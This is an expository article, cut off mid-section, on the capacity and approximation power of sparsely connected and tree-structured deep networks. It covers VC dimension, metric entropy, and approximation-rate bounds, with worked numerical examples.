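# Sparsely Connected Deep Networks: Capacity and Approximation Power

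## Connections, capacity and approximation error

A sparsely connected deep network is an artificial neural network in which each unit takes input from only a few units in the layer below. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for image recognition, are the best-known kind. A sparse network has fewer weights to fit than a fully connected one, in which each unit takes input from the whole layer below, so it can usually learn from less data. But it cannot represent some functions that a fully connected network can, and most of the theory is about when this matters.

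A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer therefore turns a vector $x$ into $\sigma(Wx+b)$, where the matrix $W$ holds the weights and the vector $b$ holds the biases. The last layer usually leaves out $\sigma$. A network is deep if it has more than one hidden layer (a layer between input and output).

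The same network is also a graph, with units as nodes and a line between two units wherever the weight connecting them may be nonzero. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, describe two common restrictions on the weights. Sparsity fixes chosen weights at zero before training starts, which removes lines from the graph. Weight sharing keeps chosen weights equal throughout training. Their measure of a network's size counts only free weights, those that training can set independently, so it ignores the zeros and counts each group of shared weights once.

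### Counting one layer three ways

For example, a layer without biases might map a 32 by 32 greyscale image (1,024 inputs) to a 32 by 32 grid of outputs.

If every output is connected to every pixel, the layer has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 free weights. If each output is connected only to the 3 by 3 block of pixels around its own position, with nine weights of its own, the layer has 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 free weights (strictly 8,836, because outputs at the border have fewer neighbours). If every position also shares the same nine weights, as in a convolutional network, the layer has 9 free weights.

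Locality reduces the number of weights from a million to nine thousand by deleting connections. Weight sharing then reduces it to nine by making connections share weights, without changing the graph. The matrix $W$ shows both effects. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, describes convolution as essentially a banded Toeplitz matrix. A banded matrix is zero away from the diagonal, which is locality, and a Toeplitz matrix is constant along each diagonal, which is weight sharing.

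### Approximation error and estimation error

Whether a smaller layer is better depends on two kinds of error. Suppose an unknown distribution produces pairs of inputs and labels, and a loss function scores each prediction. The risk $R(h)$ of a function $h$ is its expected loss on a new pair, and the empirical risk $\hat R(h)$ is its average loss on the $n$ training pairs. Empirical risk minimisation picks the function $\hat h$ in a class $H$ with the lowest empirical risk. Writing $R^*$ for the lowest risk that any function at all could have,

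$$R(\hat h)-R^* = \underbrace{R(\hat h)-\inf_{h\in H}R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{\inf_{h\in H}R(h)-R^*}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

The approximation error remains even with unlimited data, because the class may contain nothing close to the target. The estimation error comes from choosing a function with finite data. It is at most twice the largest gap between $R$ and $\hat R$ over the class, because $\hat R$ can be too low for $\hat h$ and too high for the best function in the class, each by at most that gap.

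Enlarging the class cannot raise the approximation error, but it can raise the largest gap, which becomes a maximum over more functions. For networks with $W$ free weights and $n$ training examples, Petersen and Zech derive an upper bound that behaves like $\sqrt{W/n}+W^{-r}$, up to logarithms and factors for depth, where $r$ is larger for easier targets. With 10,000 examples, $r=1$ and every constant set to one, the sum is 0.13 for 10 weights, 0.09 for 34 weights and 0.32 for 1,000. The bound is therefore smallest at an intermediate number of weights, well below the number of examples.

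That conclusion is uncertain because the formula gives only an upper bound. Petersen and Zech plot well-known image classifiers trained on the 1.2 million images of the ImageNet competition. All of them have more weights than training images, the largest by a factor of about 1,000, yet they classify new images well. The number of weights can't fully explain this performance, so some theorists use norm-based capacity, which measures the size of the weights instead. The split also assumes that training finds the minimiser $\hat h$. Gradient descent may not find it, so Schmidt-Hieber includes a separate term for how far training falls short of the minimum.

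### Three measures of capacity

To bound the largest gap, one needs a number for how rich the class is. The simplest case is a finite class. For a single function, Hoeffding's inequality makes a large gap exponentially unlikely as $n$ grows. Adding up these small probabilities over all $|H|$ functions gives a bound for the whole class at once. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every gap is at most

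$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound depends on the number of functions only through its logarithm. If we freeze the rest of the network and let each free weight in the image layer take one of ten values, $q$ free weights give at most $10^q$ functions. With a million training images and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.0035 for the shared filter with 9 weights and 0.10 for the 9,216 separate local weights. For the fully connected layer it is 1.1, which is useless because two losses between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1.

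**Metric entropy** extends this counting to classes with infinitely many functions. The covering number at distance $\varepsilon$ is the fewest functions needed so that every function in the class lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them, and the metric entropy is its logarithm. For example, suppose the class contains the functions $ax$ on inputs between 0 and 1, with slope $a$ between 0 and 1. At distance 0.1, the slopes 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover the class and no four slopes do, so the metric entropy is $\ln 5\approx1.6$. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, build a covering by rounding every weight to a grid fine enough that the network's output changes by less than $\varepsilon$. Each free weight multiplies the number of grid points, so it adds a term to the logarithm. In regression, where the outputs are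 real numbers, a formula much like the one above bounds the gap, with metric entropy in place of $\ln|H|$.

The **VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension** of a class of binary classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, one class of classifiers on a line labels the points inside some interval 1 and all others 0. These classifiers can produce all four labellings of two points, but they can't label three points 1, 0, 1, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. Their VC dimension is therefore 2.

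The VC dimension bounds the gap between the error rate on the training data and the true error rate. For half-planes, which have VC dimension 3, the bound in Petersen and Zech gives a gap of at most 0.086 with 95% probability when there are 10,000 training examples. Conversely, if the VC dimension is $k$, then for every learning algorithm trained on $n$ examples there is some distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, the algorithm's error rate exceeds that of the best function in the class by more than $\sqrt{k/(320n)}$.

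The VC dimension equals the number of free parameters for intervals and half-planes, but not in general. For example, the classifiers that output 1 where $\sin(wx)\ge0$ have a single parameter, $w$, and infinite VC dimension. The link between free weights and capacity therefore requires proof for ReLU networks.

**Rademacher complexity** depends on the inputs actually in the sample. Give each of the $n$ inputs a random sign $s_i=\pm1$, find the function in the class that matches the signs best, and average over all signs:

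$$\mathbb{E}_s\,\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the class contains only the constant functions $+1$ and $-1$. With two inputs, the two signs agree in half of the patterns, and one of the constants scores 1. In the other half, both constants score 0, so the complexity is 1/2. With 100 inputs it is about 0.08, whereas a class that can produce every pattern of signs scores 1 for any number of inputs. If the complexity is computed for the losses of the class and averaged over samples, twice the result bounds the expected largest amount by which the true risk exceeds the empirical risk. Unlike a count of weights, the complexity can be small for a huge network whose weights are small.

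### Smoothness and the curse of dimensionality

Capacity controls the estimation error. The approximation error depends on the target function, which is classically assumed to be smooth. For $0<\alpha\le1$, a function is Hölder smooth with index $\alpha$ if it is bounded and $|f(x)-f(y)|\le K|x-y|^\alpha$ for some constant $K$. For larger $\alpha$, let $m$ be the largest integer below $\alpha$. All partial derivatives up to order $m$ must exist and be bounded, and those of order $m$ must satisfy the same inequality with exponent $\alpha-m$. The function $\sqrt{|x|}$ has index 1/2 near zero, and $|x|$ has index 1.

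For such a target in $d$ variables with $\alpha\le1$, Petersen and Zech lay a grid with $M$ steps along each axis and build a ReLU network that matches the target at the grid points and interpolates linearly in between. The error is about $M^{-\alpha}$. The grid has about $M^d$ points and each needs a fixed number of weights, so accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}$ weights. For smoother targets, a local polynomial replaces the linear interpolation, and the same formula holds up to logarithmic factors. This exponential growth in $d$ is called the curse of dimensionality.

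However it is constructed, a network architecture with low VC dimension approximates some smooth functions poorly. Suppose a small bump of height about $\varepsilon$ can be present or absent at each of roughly $\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}$ grid points. Every pattern of bumps is a function of the required smoothness. An architecture that approximates all of them closely enough can, after thresholding its output, label the grid points in every possible way, so its VC dimension is at least the number of points. The worst-case error over the smoothness class is therefore at least of order $\mathrm{VCdim}^{-\alpha/d}$. *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) states the limit in this form.

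Depth changes the exponent somewhat. If the depth grows no faster than $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, $\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}$ weights are necessary, up to logarithmic factors. Much deeper networks can have more capacity per weight, but *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) gives a lower bound of order $\varepsilon^{-d/(2\alpha)}$ for any ReLU architecture when $\alpha$ is a whole number. The exponent in this bound is half as large but still proportional to $d$.

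The need for data grows in the same way. In regression with noisy labels and squared error, the estimation error of a network with $W$ weights is about $W/n$, ignoring logarithms and depth, and the squared approximation error is about $W^{-2\alpha/d}$. The two are equal at $W=n^{d/(2\alpha+d)}$, where both are $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. This is also the minimax rate, meaning that no method of any kind has a worst-case error over the smoothness class that falls faster. With $\alpha=2$ and all constants set to one, the formulas give:

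| Input variables | Weights for error 0.1 | Examples for squared error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 316 |
| 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 100 | $10^{50}$ | $10^{52}$ |
| 1,024 | $10^{512}$ | $10^{514}$ |

The last row is the small greyscale image. Networks do learn from images, so image tasks must have some structure beyond smoothness. Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, draw the same conclusion and study two candidates together: inputs that lie near a set of much lower dimension than $d$, and compositional sparsity, where the target is a composition of functions that each take few inputs. Compositional sparsity might give a reason to delete connections. A low-dimensional input set gives no particular reason to do so, because it helps fully connected networks as well.

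### What "sparse" refers to

A network is sparsely connected when most of its weights are zero. In a convolutional network, the designer fixes the positions of the nonzero weights in advance. Schmidt-Hieber instead allows at most $s$ nonzero weights anywhere in a large network. This class is richer because the positions are not fixed and must also be learned from the data.

A network has sparse activations when most of its units output zero most of the time. A unit can be inactive this often even when it is connected to every input. For ten inputs drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the unit $\sigma(x_1+\dots+x_{10}-9.5)$ has ten connections, all with weight 1, but is active less than once in a billion draws. The unit $\sigma(x_1-0.5)$ has only one connection and is active half the time. Sparse activations don't reduce the number of free weights, and the counts above don't apply to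 them.

Sparsity can also be a property of the task, as when the target depends on few variables. If a label depends on only 2 of 1,024 pixels, the relevant dimension is $d=2$ once the learner has found those two pixels. Most image tasks are not like this. Compositional sparsity is a weaker condition, because the target may depend on every pixel as long as each step of its computation takes few inputs.

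Two targets on the 32 by 32 image show how removing connections can affect approximation error. The first is total contrast, the sum over all pixels of the absolute difference between a pixel and its right-hand neighbour, with missing neighbours counted as zero. Since $|a-b|=\sigma(a-b)+\sigma(b-a)$, two shared 3 by 3 filters followed by a plain sum compute it with zero approximation error, using 18 free weights.

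The second target is the product of the brightness of two opposite corner pixels, each between 0 and 1. In a weighted sum of 3 by 3 units, no unit depends on both corners. Suppose four images differ only in these corners, which are set to (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), and the network's four outputs are combined with signs +, −, −, +. The result is always 0, but the same combination of the target values is 1. The network must therefore be wrong by at least 1/4 on at least one of the four images, regardless of how many filters it has or how much data it is trained on. A fully connected layer with enough units can approximate the product as closely as desired. Some deeper local networks can too, but a stack of 3 by 3 layers needs at least sixteen layers before any unit depends on both corners.

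Deleting connections thus adds no error for one target and a fixed error for another. Let $H$ be the set of functions that a fully connected network can compute, and let $H'\subset H$ be the subset it can compute when most weights are zero or shared, so that $H'$ has much lower capacity. The problem is to determine for which targets $f$ the error $\inf_{h\in H'}\|f-h\|$ is almost as small as $\inf_{h\in H}\|f-h\|$.

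## How the number of connections limits capacity and accuracy

Deleting connections lowers the known bounds on a ReLU network's capacity roughly in proportion to the number deleted. It also limits accuracy, because a network with few connections can encode only a limited amount of information about its target.

### VC dimension and depth

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, study ReLU networks with $W$ weights, biases included, and $L$ layers. They prove that the largest VC dimension of any such network lies between

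$$c\,WL\log(W/L)\quad\text{and}\quad C\,WL\log W$$

for some constants $c$ and $C$. The upper bound holds for every arrangement of connections, so for a sparse network $W$ counts only the connections it has. The lower bound comes from one network built for the purpose, and another sparse network of the same size may have a much lower VC dimension. Both bounds give each connection its own weight and take no account of weight sharing.

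The proof of the upper bound fixes $m$ input points and varies the weights. At each point, the input to a first-layer unit is a linear function of the weights. The unit is active only where this function is positive, so each pair of a unit and a point cuts the space of weights in two. Together, these cuts divide the space into regions where no first-layer unit switches on or off at any of the points. Within each region, the inputs to the second layer are polynomials of degree 2 in the weights, and their signs cut the region into smaller ones. This continues layer by layer up to the output, whose sign is the label.

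By a classical lemma, $m$ polynomials of degree $D$ in $q$ variables have at most $2(2emD/q)^q$ combinations of signs, provided $m\ge q$. Each layer therefore multiplies the bound on the number of regions by a factor whose exponent is the number of weights that affect that layer.

Depth affects the bound through these exponents. The output of an active ReLU unit still varies with the weights below it, so the first-layer weights count again at every later layer. If $W_i$ is the number of weights in layers 1 to $i$, the exponents add up to $W_1+\dots+W_L$, which lies between $W$ and $LW$. Labelling $m$ points in every way requires $2^m$ combinations of signs, so $m$ can be at most about this sum times a logarithmic factor. Weights near the input add the most to the bound because they affect the most layers. If the units output only 0 or 1, the outputs of a layer are constant within each region,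 so earlier weights are not counted again at later layers. The largest VC dimension is then of order $W\log W$ at any depth.

In the lower-bound construction, a ReLU network uses the extra capacity by storing $n$ weights as binary fractions with $m$ digits each. One part of the input selects a weight, another selects a digit, and the network outputs that digit. The digits can be chosen freely, so the network can produce every possible labeling of the $mn$ weight-digit pairs.

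The network needs layers to extract the digits. When it extracts one digit at a time, the construction for 10,000 ten-digit weights has 53 layers and 10,322 weights in total, and its VC dimension is at least 100,000. Bartlett and colleagues reduce the number of layers by extracting several digits at once, with more units per layer. With five digits at a time, 13 layers and 11,090 weights are enough for the same 100,000 points. Both networks store about ten labels per weight.

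### Metric entropy by rounding the weights

The VC bounds allow weights of any size. Metric entropy is infinite in that case, so Ou and Bölcskei require every weight to lie between $-T$ and $T$, with $T\ge1$. For fully connected ReLU networks with depth $L$ and at most $N$ units in any layer, and inputs between 0 and 1, the metric entropy at distance $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$C\,N^2L\,\log_2\frac{(N+1)^L\,T^L}{\varepsilon}.$$

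If $N$ and $L$ are at least 60, it is also at least the same expression with a smaller constant. The factor $N^2L$ is roughly the number of weights, and the logarithm is roughly the number of binary digits that matter in each weight. Since the logarithm grows in proportion to $L$, depth contributes two factors of $L$, as it does for the VC dimension. The proof gives an upper constant of 30 and a lower constant of about one in 92 million, so the bounds determine the rate of growth but not the value for any particular network.

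The upper bound comes from rounding. Round every weight towards zero to a multiple of $2^{-b}$, which changes it by at most $2^{-b}$. To see what this does to the output, suppose first that only the weights in layer $i$ change. Each earlier layer can enlarge the values passing through it by a factor of at most $(N+1)T$, so the inputs to layer $i$ are at most $((N+1)T)^{i-1}$. A unit in layer $i$ adds up at most $N$ products and a bias, so its output changes by at most

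$$(N+1)\,((N+1)T)^{i-1}\,2^{-b}.$$

ReLU never enlarges a difference, and each later layer multiplies it by at most $NT$. The final output therefore changes by at most $(N+1)^LT^{L-1}2^{-b}$. Rounding all $L$ layers one after another changes the output by at most $L$ times this bound.

Now choose $b$ just large enough to make this total at most $\varepsilon$:

$$b=\left\lceil\log_2\frac{L(N+1)^LT^{L-1}}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil.$$

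The rounded networks then form a covering. Each rounded weight has at most $4T\cdot2^b$ possible values. With $W$ weights, there are at most $(4T\cdot2^b)^W$ rounded networks, a number whose logarithm is $W(b+2+\log_2T)$. For a fully connected network, $W$ is about $N^2L$, which gives the bound.

For networks with at most $s$ nonzero weights, in any positions, Ou and Bölcskei prove an upper bound on metric entropy of the same form, with $s$ in place of $N^2L$ whenever $s$ is smaller. Rounding towards zero keeps zero weights at zero, so the rounded network has no more nonzero weights than the original. For the lower bound, they use the fact that the sparse class contains fully connected networks of width about $\sqrt{s/L}$, which have about $s$ weights. The sparse class therefore has at least about as much metric entropy as these networks. Apart from constants, the lower bound differs from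 the upper bound only in having $\sqrt{s/L}$ instead of $N$ inside the logarithm.

### A network of width 1,000 with 10 layers

A fully connected network with 1,000 inputs and 10 layers of 1,000 units has $10^7$ weights, not counting the biases and the final output unit, which add little. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the rounding argument needs $b=110$ digits after the binary point to give a covering at distance 0.01. With the sign, each weight takes 111 bits, so the metric entropy is at most about 1.1 billion bits.

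If each unit instead has only 10 inputs from the layer below (a fan-in of 10), in positions fixed before training, the network has $10^5$ weights. Each unit adds up only 10 products and a bias, so 11 replaces 1,001 in the rounding argument and 46 bits per weight are enough. The total is 4.6 million bits, about 240 times less than for the fully connected network. A factor of 100 comes from having fewer weights, and the other 2.4 from the slower growth of rounding errors.

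If training also determines which connections exist, the covering must include every possible pattern of connections. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to connect a unit to 10 of 1,000 inputs, so recording the pattern for one unit takes 78 bits, or 7.8 bits per connection.

| Connections | Weights | Bits per weight | Bits per position | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $10^7$ | 111 | 0 | 1.1 billion |
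| 10 per unit, fixed | $10^5$ | 46 | 0 | 4.6 million |
| 10 per unit, chosen | $10^5$ | 46 | 7.8 | 5.4 million |
| 100,000 in total, anywhere | $10^5$ | 111 | 8.1 | 11.9 million |

Specifying the positions therefore takes far fewer bits than specifying the weights. This is why the general bound for $s$ nonzero weights has the same form as a bound for a fixed pattern. Ou and Bölcskei count the positions more crudely, at about 23 bits per connection here, but this is still much less than the 111 bits for the weight. The last row is pessimistic, because 100,000 connections can't give every unit 1,000 inputs. Still, it suggests that limiting fan-in may lower capacity more than fixing the positions does.

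The VC bounds behave similarly. If the weights are spread evenly over the layers, $W_1+\dots+W_{10}=5.5W$, so Bartlett and colleagues' explicit upper bound is about 1.3 billion for the fully connected network and 13 million for the fixed sparse one. The logarithm in this bound depends only on the number of units in each layer, so the bound falls by a factor of 100, as the number of connections does. Letting training choose each unit's 10 inputs adds less than a million to the sparse network's bound.

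In regression, the bound on the estimation error is roughly the metric entropy divided by the number of examples, so the fixed sparse network needs about 1/240 as many examples for the same worst-case guarantee.

### The fewest connections for a given accuracy

Lower capacity helps only if the network can still approximate its target. In *Optimal Approximation with Sparsely Connected Deep Neural Networks*, Bölcskei, Grohs and colleagues (2018) study the minimum number of connections this requires, however they are arranged. They treat a network as a compressed file that describes its target.

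Suppose we want to store any function from a target class as a string of bits from which we can reconstruct it with root-mean-square error at most $\varepsilon$. The shortest length that works for the whole class typically grows like $\varepsilon^{-1/\gamma^*}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The number $\gamma^*$ is the optimal exponent of the class, and a larger exponent means a simpler class.

For functions of $d$ variables with smoothness $\alpha$, the exponent is $\alpha/d$, so the string needs about $\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}$ bits. In the earlier bump argument, this is one bit per grid point, which records whether the point has a bump. Bölcskei and colleagues state the exponent for Besov spaces, which measure smoothness on average instead of at every point.

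A network can serve as such a string. Write down the number of connections, the number of layers and the number of units in each layer. Then list, for each unit, the units in the next layer that it connects to, and finally list the weights. If each weight takes at most a constant times $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, a network with $W$ connections takes at most

$$C_0\,W\log_2(W)\,\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

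bits. If such networks approximate every function in the class with error at most $\varepsilon$, this length can't be less than the shortest possible one. The number of connections must therefore grow at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-1/\gamma^*}$, up to logarithmic factors. The file includes the list of connections, so the limit applies even if every target gets a network with its own pattern.

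Sparse networks reach this limit for many classes. Approximation theory has long used sums of simple building blocks, such as wavelets, which are short waves at different positions and scales. Suppose a small network with at most $R$ connections can approximate any one block as closely as desired. Then $M$ of these networks, placed side by side, can approximate a sum of $M$ blocks if their outputs are added with the right coefficients. The combined network has about $RM$ connections and is sparse because the small networks are not connected to one another.

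Bölcskei and colleagues prove that sparse networks reach the optimal exponent for a function class whenever building blocks from a broad family do. This family includes wavelets and shearlets (stretched, slanted waves suited to edges). The proof covers smooth versions of ReLU and certain sigmoidal activation functions.

One example is the class of cartoon-like functions, which model images made of smooth regions separated by smooth edges. If $\beta$ measures the smoothness of both the regions and the edges, the optimal exponent is $\beta/2$. This is the same as for images of smoothness $\beta$ without edges, so the jumps in brightness don't change the rate. In the paper's numerical experiments, stochastic gradient descent found networks whose error fell at close to the optimal rate.

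### Weight precision and weight magnitude

The argument needs a limit on the bits per weight because a single weight could otherwise encode the whole target. In 1999, for example, Maiorov and Pinkus proved that a three-layer network with at most $21d^2+15d+3$ connections can approximate any continuous function on the $d$-dimensional unit cube as closely as desired, using a specially constructed activation function that is smooth and strictly increasing. For two variables, 117 connections are enough for any accuracy. But Bölcskei and colleagues show that the weights in such a network must grow faster than any power of $1/\varepsilon$ as the error $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

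They rule this out by fixing the depth and requiring the weights to be at most a polynomial in the number of connections. Under these conditions, and for activation functions such as ReLU that can't change too abruptly, rounding each weight to a constant times $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits reduces accuracy only slightly. Hong (2021), in *Optimal Approximation with Sparse Neural Networks and Applications*, explains why the polynomial limit is generous. A whole number between 1 and $K$ takes about $\log_2K$ bits to store, so raising $K$ from a thousand to a million only doubles the storage, from about 10 bits to 20.

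As depth grows, each weight can encode more information even if it stays small, so very deep networks can use fewer connections but need more bits per weight. Ou and Bölcskei consider functions of one variable with slope at most 1, for which $\gamma^*=1$. ReLU networks of fixed width and depth $L$ can approximate these functions with error of order $L^{-2}$, using only weights between −1 and 1. Accuracy $\varepsilon$ thus takes about $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$ connections. That is fewer than the limit of $\varepsilon^{-1}$, but each weight needs about $L$ bits, so the network still uses about $L^2=1/\varepsilon$ bits in total, which is what the class requires.

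Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, determine the exchange rate at fixed depth. Their activation function is a triangular wave for positive inputs and $2^t-1$ for negative inputs $t$. For targets with smoothness $\alpha\le1$, width $N\ge2d+3$ and $b\ge2$ bits per weight, the smallest possible worst-case error is of order

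$$(N^2b)^{-\alpha/d}.$$

At fixed depth, $N^2b$ is roughly the total number of bits in the network, and one can divide these bits between width and precision in any way. For example, let $d=2$ and $\alpha=1$, and set all constants to one. An error of 0.01 then requires $N^2b=10{,}000$. A network can meet this with about 71 units per layer if every weight is −1, 0 or 1, or with 7 if each weight has about 204 bits.

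Large weights can replace width in the same way. With $T$ again the largest allowed weight magnitude, $\log(eNT)$ takes the place of $b$ in the formula. For two variables, Li and colleagues build a network with six hidden layers and at most 43 nonzero parameters that can achieve any error $\varepsilon > 0$, provided $\log T$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-2}$. With constants set to one, an error of 0.01 requires a weight limit with more than 4,000 decimal digits, so the construction shows what is possible in theory but is hardly a practical design.

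ReLU networks of fixed depth can't trade size for larger or more precise weights in this way. Even with unlimited weights, their worst-case error is at least of order $(N^2\log N)^{-\alpha/d}$. A ReLU network of fixed size can only switch between rising and falling a limited number of times, whereas a triangular wave oscillates more often when a larger weight scales its input. The trade doesn't reduce the amount of data needed either. The metric entropy of Li and colleagues' networks also grows with $N^2b$, so a small network with very precise weights has as much capacity as a wide one with coarse weights.

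### What "no large loss" means

Sparse networks cannot meet the strictest requirement, which is to approximate every function that the fully connected network can compute, because their metric entropy is too small. If every function in the fully connected class $H$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of some function in the sparse class $H'$, then by the triangle inequality any covering of $H'$ at distance $\varepsilon$ also covers $H$ at distance $2\varepsilon$. $H'$ must therefore have at least as much metric entropy at distance $\varepsilon$ as $H$ has at $2\varepsilon$.

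Ou and Bölcskei's bounds imply that, to match the capacity of a fully connected class with the same width $N$, depth $L$ and weight limit, a sparse class needs on the order of $N^2L$ nonzero weights, the same order as the fully connected network. A sparse class with much lower capacity cannot represent every function that the fully connected class can.

A useful definition of "no large loss" must therefore name a class of targets. Sparse networks have no large loss on a class with optimal exponent $\gamma^*$ if, for every $\gamma<\gamma^*$, their worst-case error over the class is at most of order $W^{-\gamma}$ with $W$ connections. Under the conditions on depth and weights above, no arrangement of $W$ connections achieves an exponent larger than $\gamma^*$.

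This definition compares networks with equal numbers of connections. A fully connected network has more connections than a sparse one of the same width and may be more accurate. In the example with 1,000 units per layer, reducing the number of connections from $10^7$ to $10^5$ multiplies the optimal error $W^{-\gamma^*}$ by $100^{\gamma^*}$. For targets with smoothness $\alpha=2$ in four variables, $\gamma^*=1/2$. With constants set to one, the error rises tenfold, from 0.0003 to 0.003. In 100 variables, $\gamma^*=0.02$ and the error rises only from 0.72 to 0.79. Sparsity adds little error in this case because even the fully connected network approximates the worst targets very badly.

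So a small loss from deleting connections doesn't mean the sparse network is accurate. No pattern of connections avoids the need for the $10^{50}$ weights that the earlier table gives for 100 variables, because the limit comes from the number of bits it takes to describe the targets. To avoid the curse of dimensionality at this precision, the targets must come from a class whose members take far fewer bits to describe.

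## Networks whose connections form a tree

In a tree-structured network, every unit sends its output to one unit in the layer above. This is the fewest connections a network can have while still using all its units. Chui, Lin and Zhou (2019), in *Deep Net Tree Structure for Balance of Capacity and Approximation Ability*, propose trees as a compromise between fully connected networks, which approximate well but have a large capacity, and convolutional networks, which have few free weights but whose approximation power was poorly understood at the time.

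The lowest layer consists of groups. Each group has one unit per input variable, and each unit reads only its own variable. The group outputs a weighted sum,

$$h_0(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}a_j\,\phi(w_jx_j+b_j),$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function. A group at level $k$ combines $N_k$ separate groups from the level below:

$$h_k(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N_k}a_j\,\phi\big(h_{k-1}^{(j)}(x)+b_j\big).$$

The single group at level $L$ gives the network's output. Each lowest group is meant to extract one feature of the input, such as whether the input lies in a certain region, so that the layers above only have to combine features. Every group has its own weights. The units form a tree only if the inputs are left out, because each input variable feeds into every lowest group.

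Level $k$ has $N_kN_{k+1}\cdots N_L$ units. Each unit has a bias and an outgoing weight, and the lowest units also have an input weight. With $N_0=d$, the number of free weights is therefore

$$A_L=2\sum_{k=0}^{L}N_kN_{k+1}\cdots N_L+N_0N_1\cdots N_L.$$

For example, with four inputs, $L=2$ and $N_1=N_2=2$, the levels have 16, 4 and 2 units, so $A_2=2(16+4+2)+16=60$. A fully connected network with the same layers has 160 free weights. The table extends the comparison to larger binary trees (all $N_k=2$ above the lowest level).

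| Inputs | $L$ | Units | Free weights in the tree | Free weights if fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22 | 60 | 160 |
| 4 | 5 | 190 | 508 | 5,480 |
| 1,024 | 5 | 32,830 | 98,428 | 34.6 million |

Most of the saving comes from the bottom of the network, where the layers are widest.

### Covering the class one layer at a time

Suppose that all weights lie between $-B$ and $B$, where $B$ is at least $A_L$, and that the activation function has values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1. The logistic function is one example. Chui, Lin and Zhou prove that the covering number at distance $\varepsilon\le1$ is then at most

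$$\left(\frac{2^{L+5/2}\,B^{L+1}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2A_L}.$$

If the slope can be as large as $c>1$, the fraction gains a factor of $c^{L+3/2}$. Taking the logarithm shows that the metric entropy grows in proportion to the number of weights, with each weight contributing about $2(L+1)\log B+2\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

The proof combines small coverings into larger ones. Suppose one finite set of functions covers a class $F$ at distance $\varepsilon$ and another covers $G$ at distance $\nu$. Adding every pair of functions from the two sets gives a covering of all sums $f+g$ at distance $\varepsilon+\nu$, so the covering numbers multiply. If functions in $F$ are at most $R_1$ in size and those in $G$ at most $R_2$, multiplying the pairs instead gives a covering of all products $fg$ at distance $R_2\varepsilon+R_1\nu$. An activation function with slope at most 1 never enlarges a difference, so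 applying it to both a class and its covering leaves the distance unchanged.

We can cover a group at level $k$ at distance $\varepsilon$ by covering each of its $N_k$ terms $a\,\phi(h+b)$ at distance $\varepsilon/N_k$. In each term, $a$ is no larger than $B$ and $\phi(h+b)$ is no larger than 1. If each factor may cause half the error, $a$ must be accurate to $\varepsilon/(2N_k)$ and $\phi(h+b)$ to $\varepsilon/(2N_kB)$. Splitting the error allowed in $\phi(h+b)$ equally between $b$ and $h$ means covering the groups at level $k-1$ at distance $\varepsilon/(4N_kB)$.

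The same step then applies to those groups, and so on down to the inputs. Each of the $L+1$ levels reduces the distance by a factor proportional to $N_kB$, so the bound contains a power of $B$ of order $L+1$. The product of all the $N_k$ is less than $A_L$, and so less than $B$, so it adds little to the bound.

The argument works only for trees because it treats the groups below a unit as separate. If a unit fed two parents, the recursion would count its weights twice, and the weights of the units below it at least twice. The bound would then grow with the number of paths through the network instead of the number of weights.

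*Realizing data features by deep nets* (Guo, Shi and Lin, 2019) had earlier bounded the covering number for any fixed pattern of connections, with or without shared weights. For $W$ free weights, $L$ hidden layers and at most $D$ units in a layer, the bound is $(cBD)^{3(L+1)^2W}\varepsilon^{-W}$, where $c$ is an unspecified constant. The exponent of $B$ per weight grows like $L^2$, whereas for trees it grows like $L+1$. For the tree with 508 weights in the table, with $B=508$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the tree theorem gives 136 bits per weight, and the general bound gives about 2,360 if $c=1$.

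This comparison overstates the benefit of the tree. Guo and colleagues point out that, for piecewise linear activation functions such as ReLU, the VC bound of Bartlett and colleagues leads to order $L$ for any pattern of connections. Ou and Bölcskei's rounding argument also leads to order $L$. The extra factor of $L$ therefore comes from the earlier proof, and the tree lowers capacity mainly because it has fewer weights.

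The tree theorem doesn't cover ReLU, because the product step requires a bound on $|\phi|$. Chui, Lin and Zhou could get only an exponent of order $L^2$ for ReLU trees with the older technique, and they left improving it to future work. Ou and Bölcskei's later bound for sparse ReLU networks applies to trees and gives an exponent of order $L$.

### Why the weights must be bounded

Maiorov and Pinkus's 1999 network, which approximates any continuous function with a fixed number of connections, is itself a tree. Pinkus (1999), in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, gives the proof. It starts from Kolmogorov's superposition theorem, which states that every continuous function on the $d$-dimensional unit cube has the form

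$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{2d+1}g\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d}\lambda_j\,\psi_i(x_j)\Big).$$

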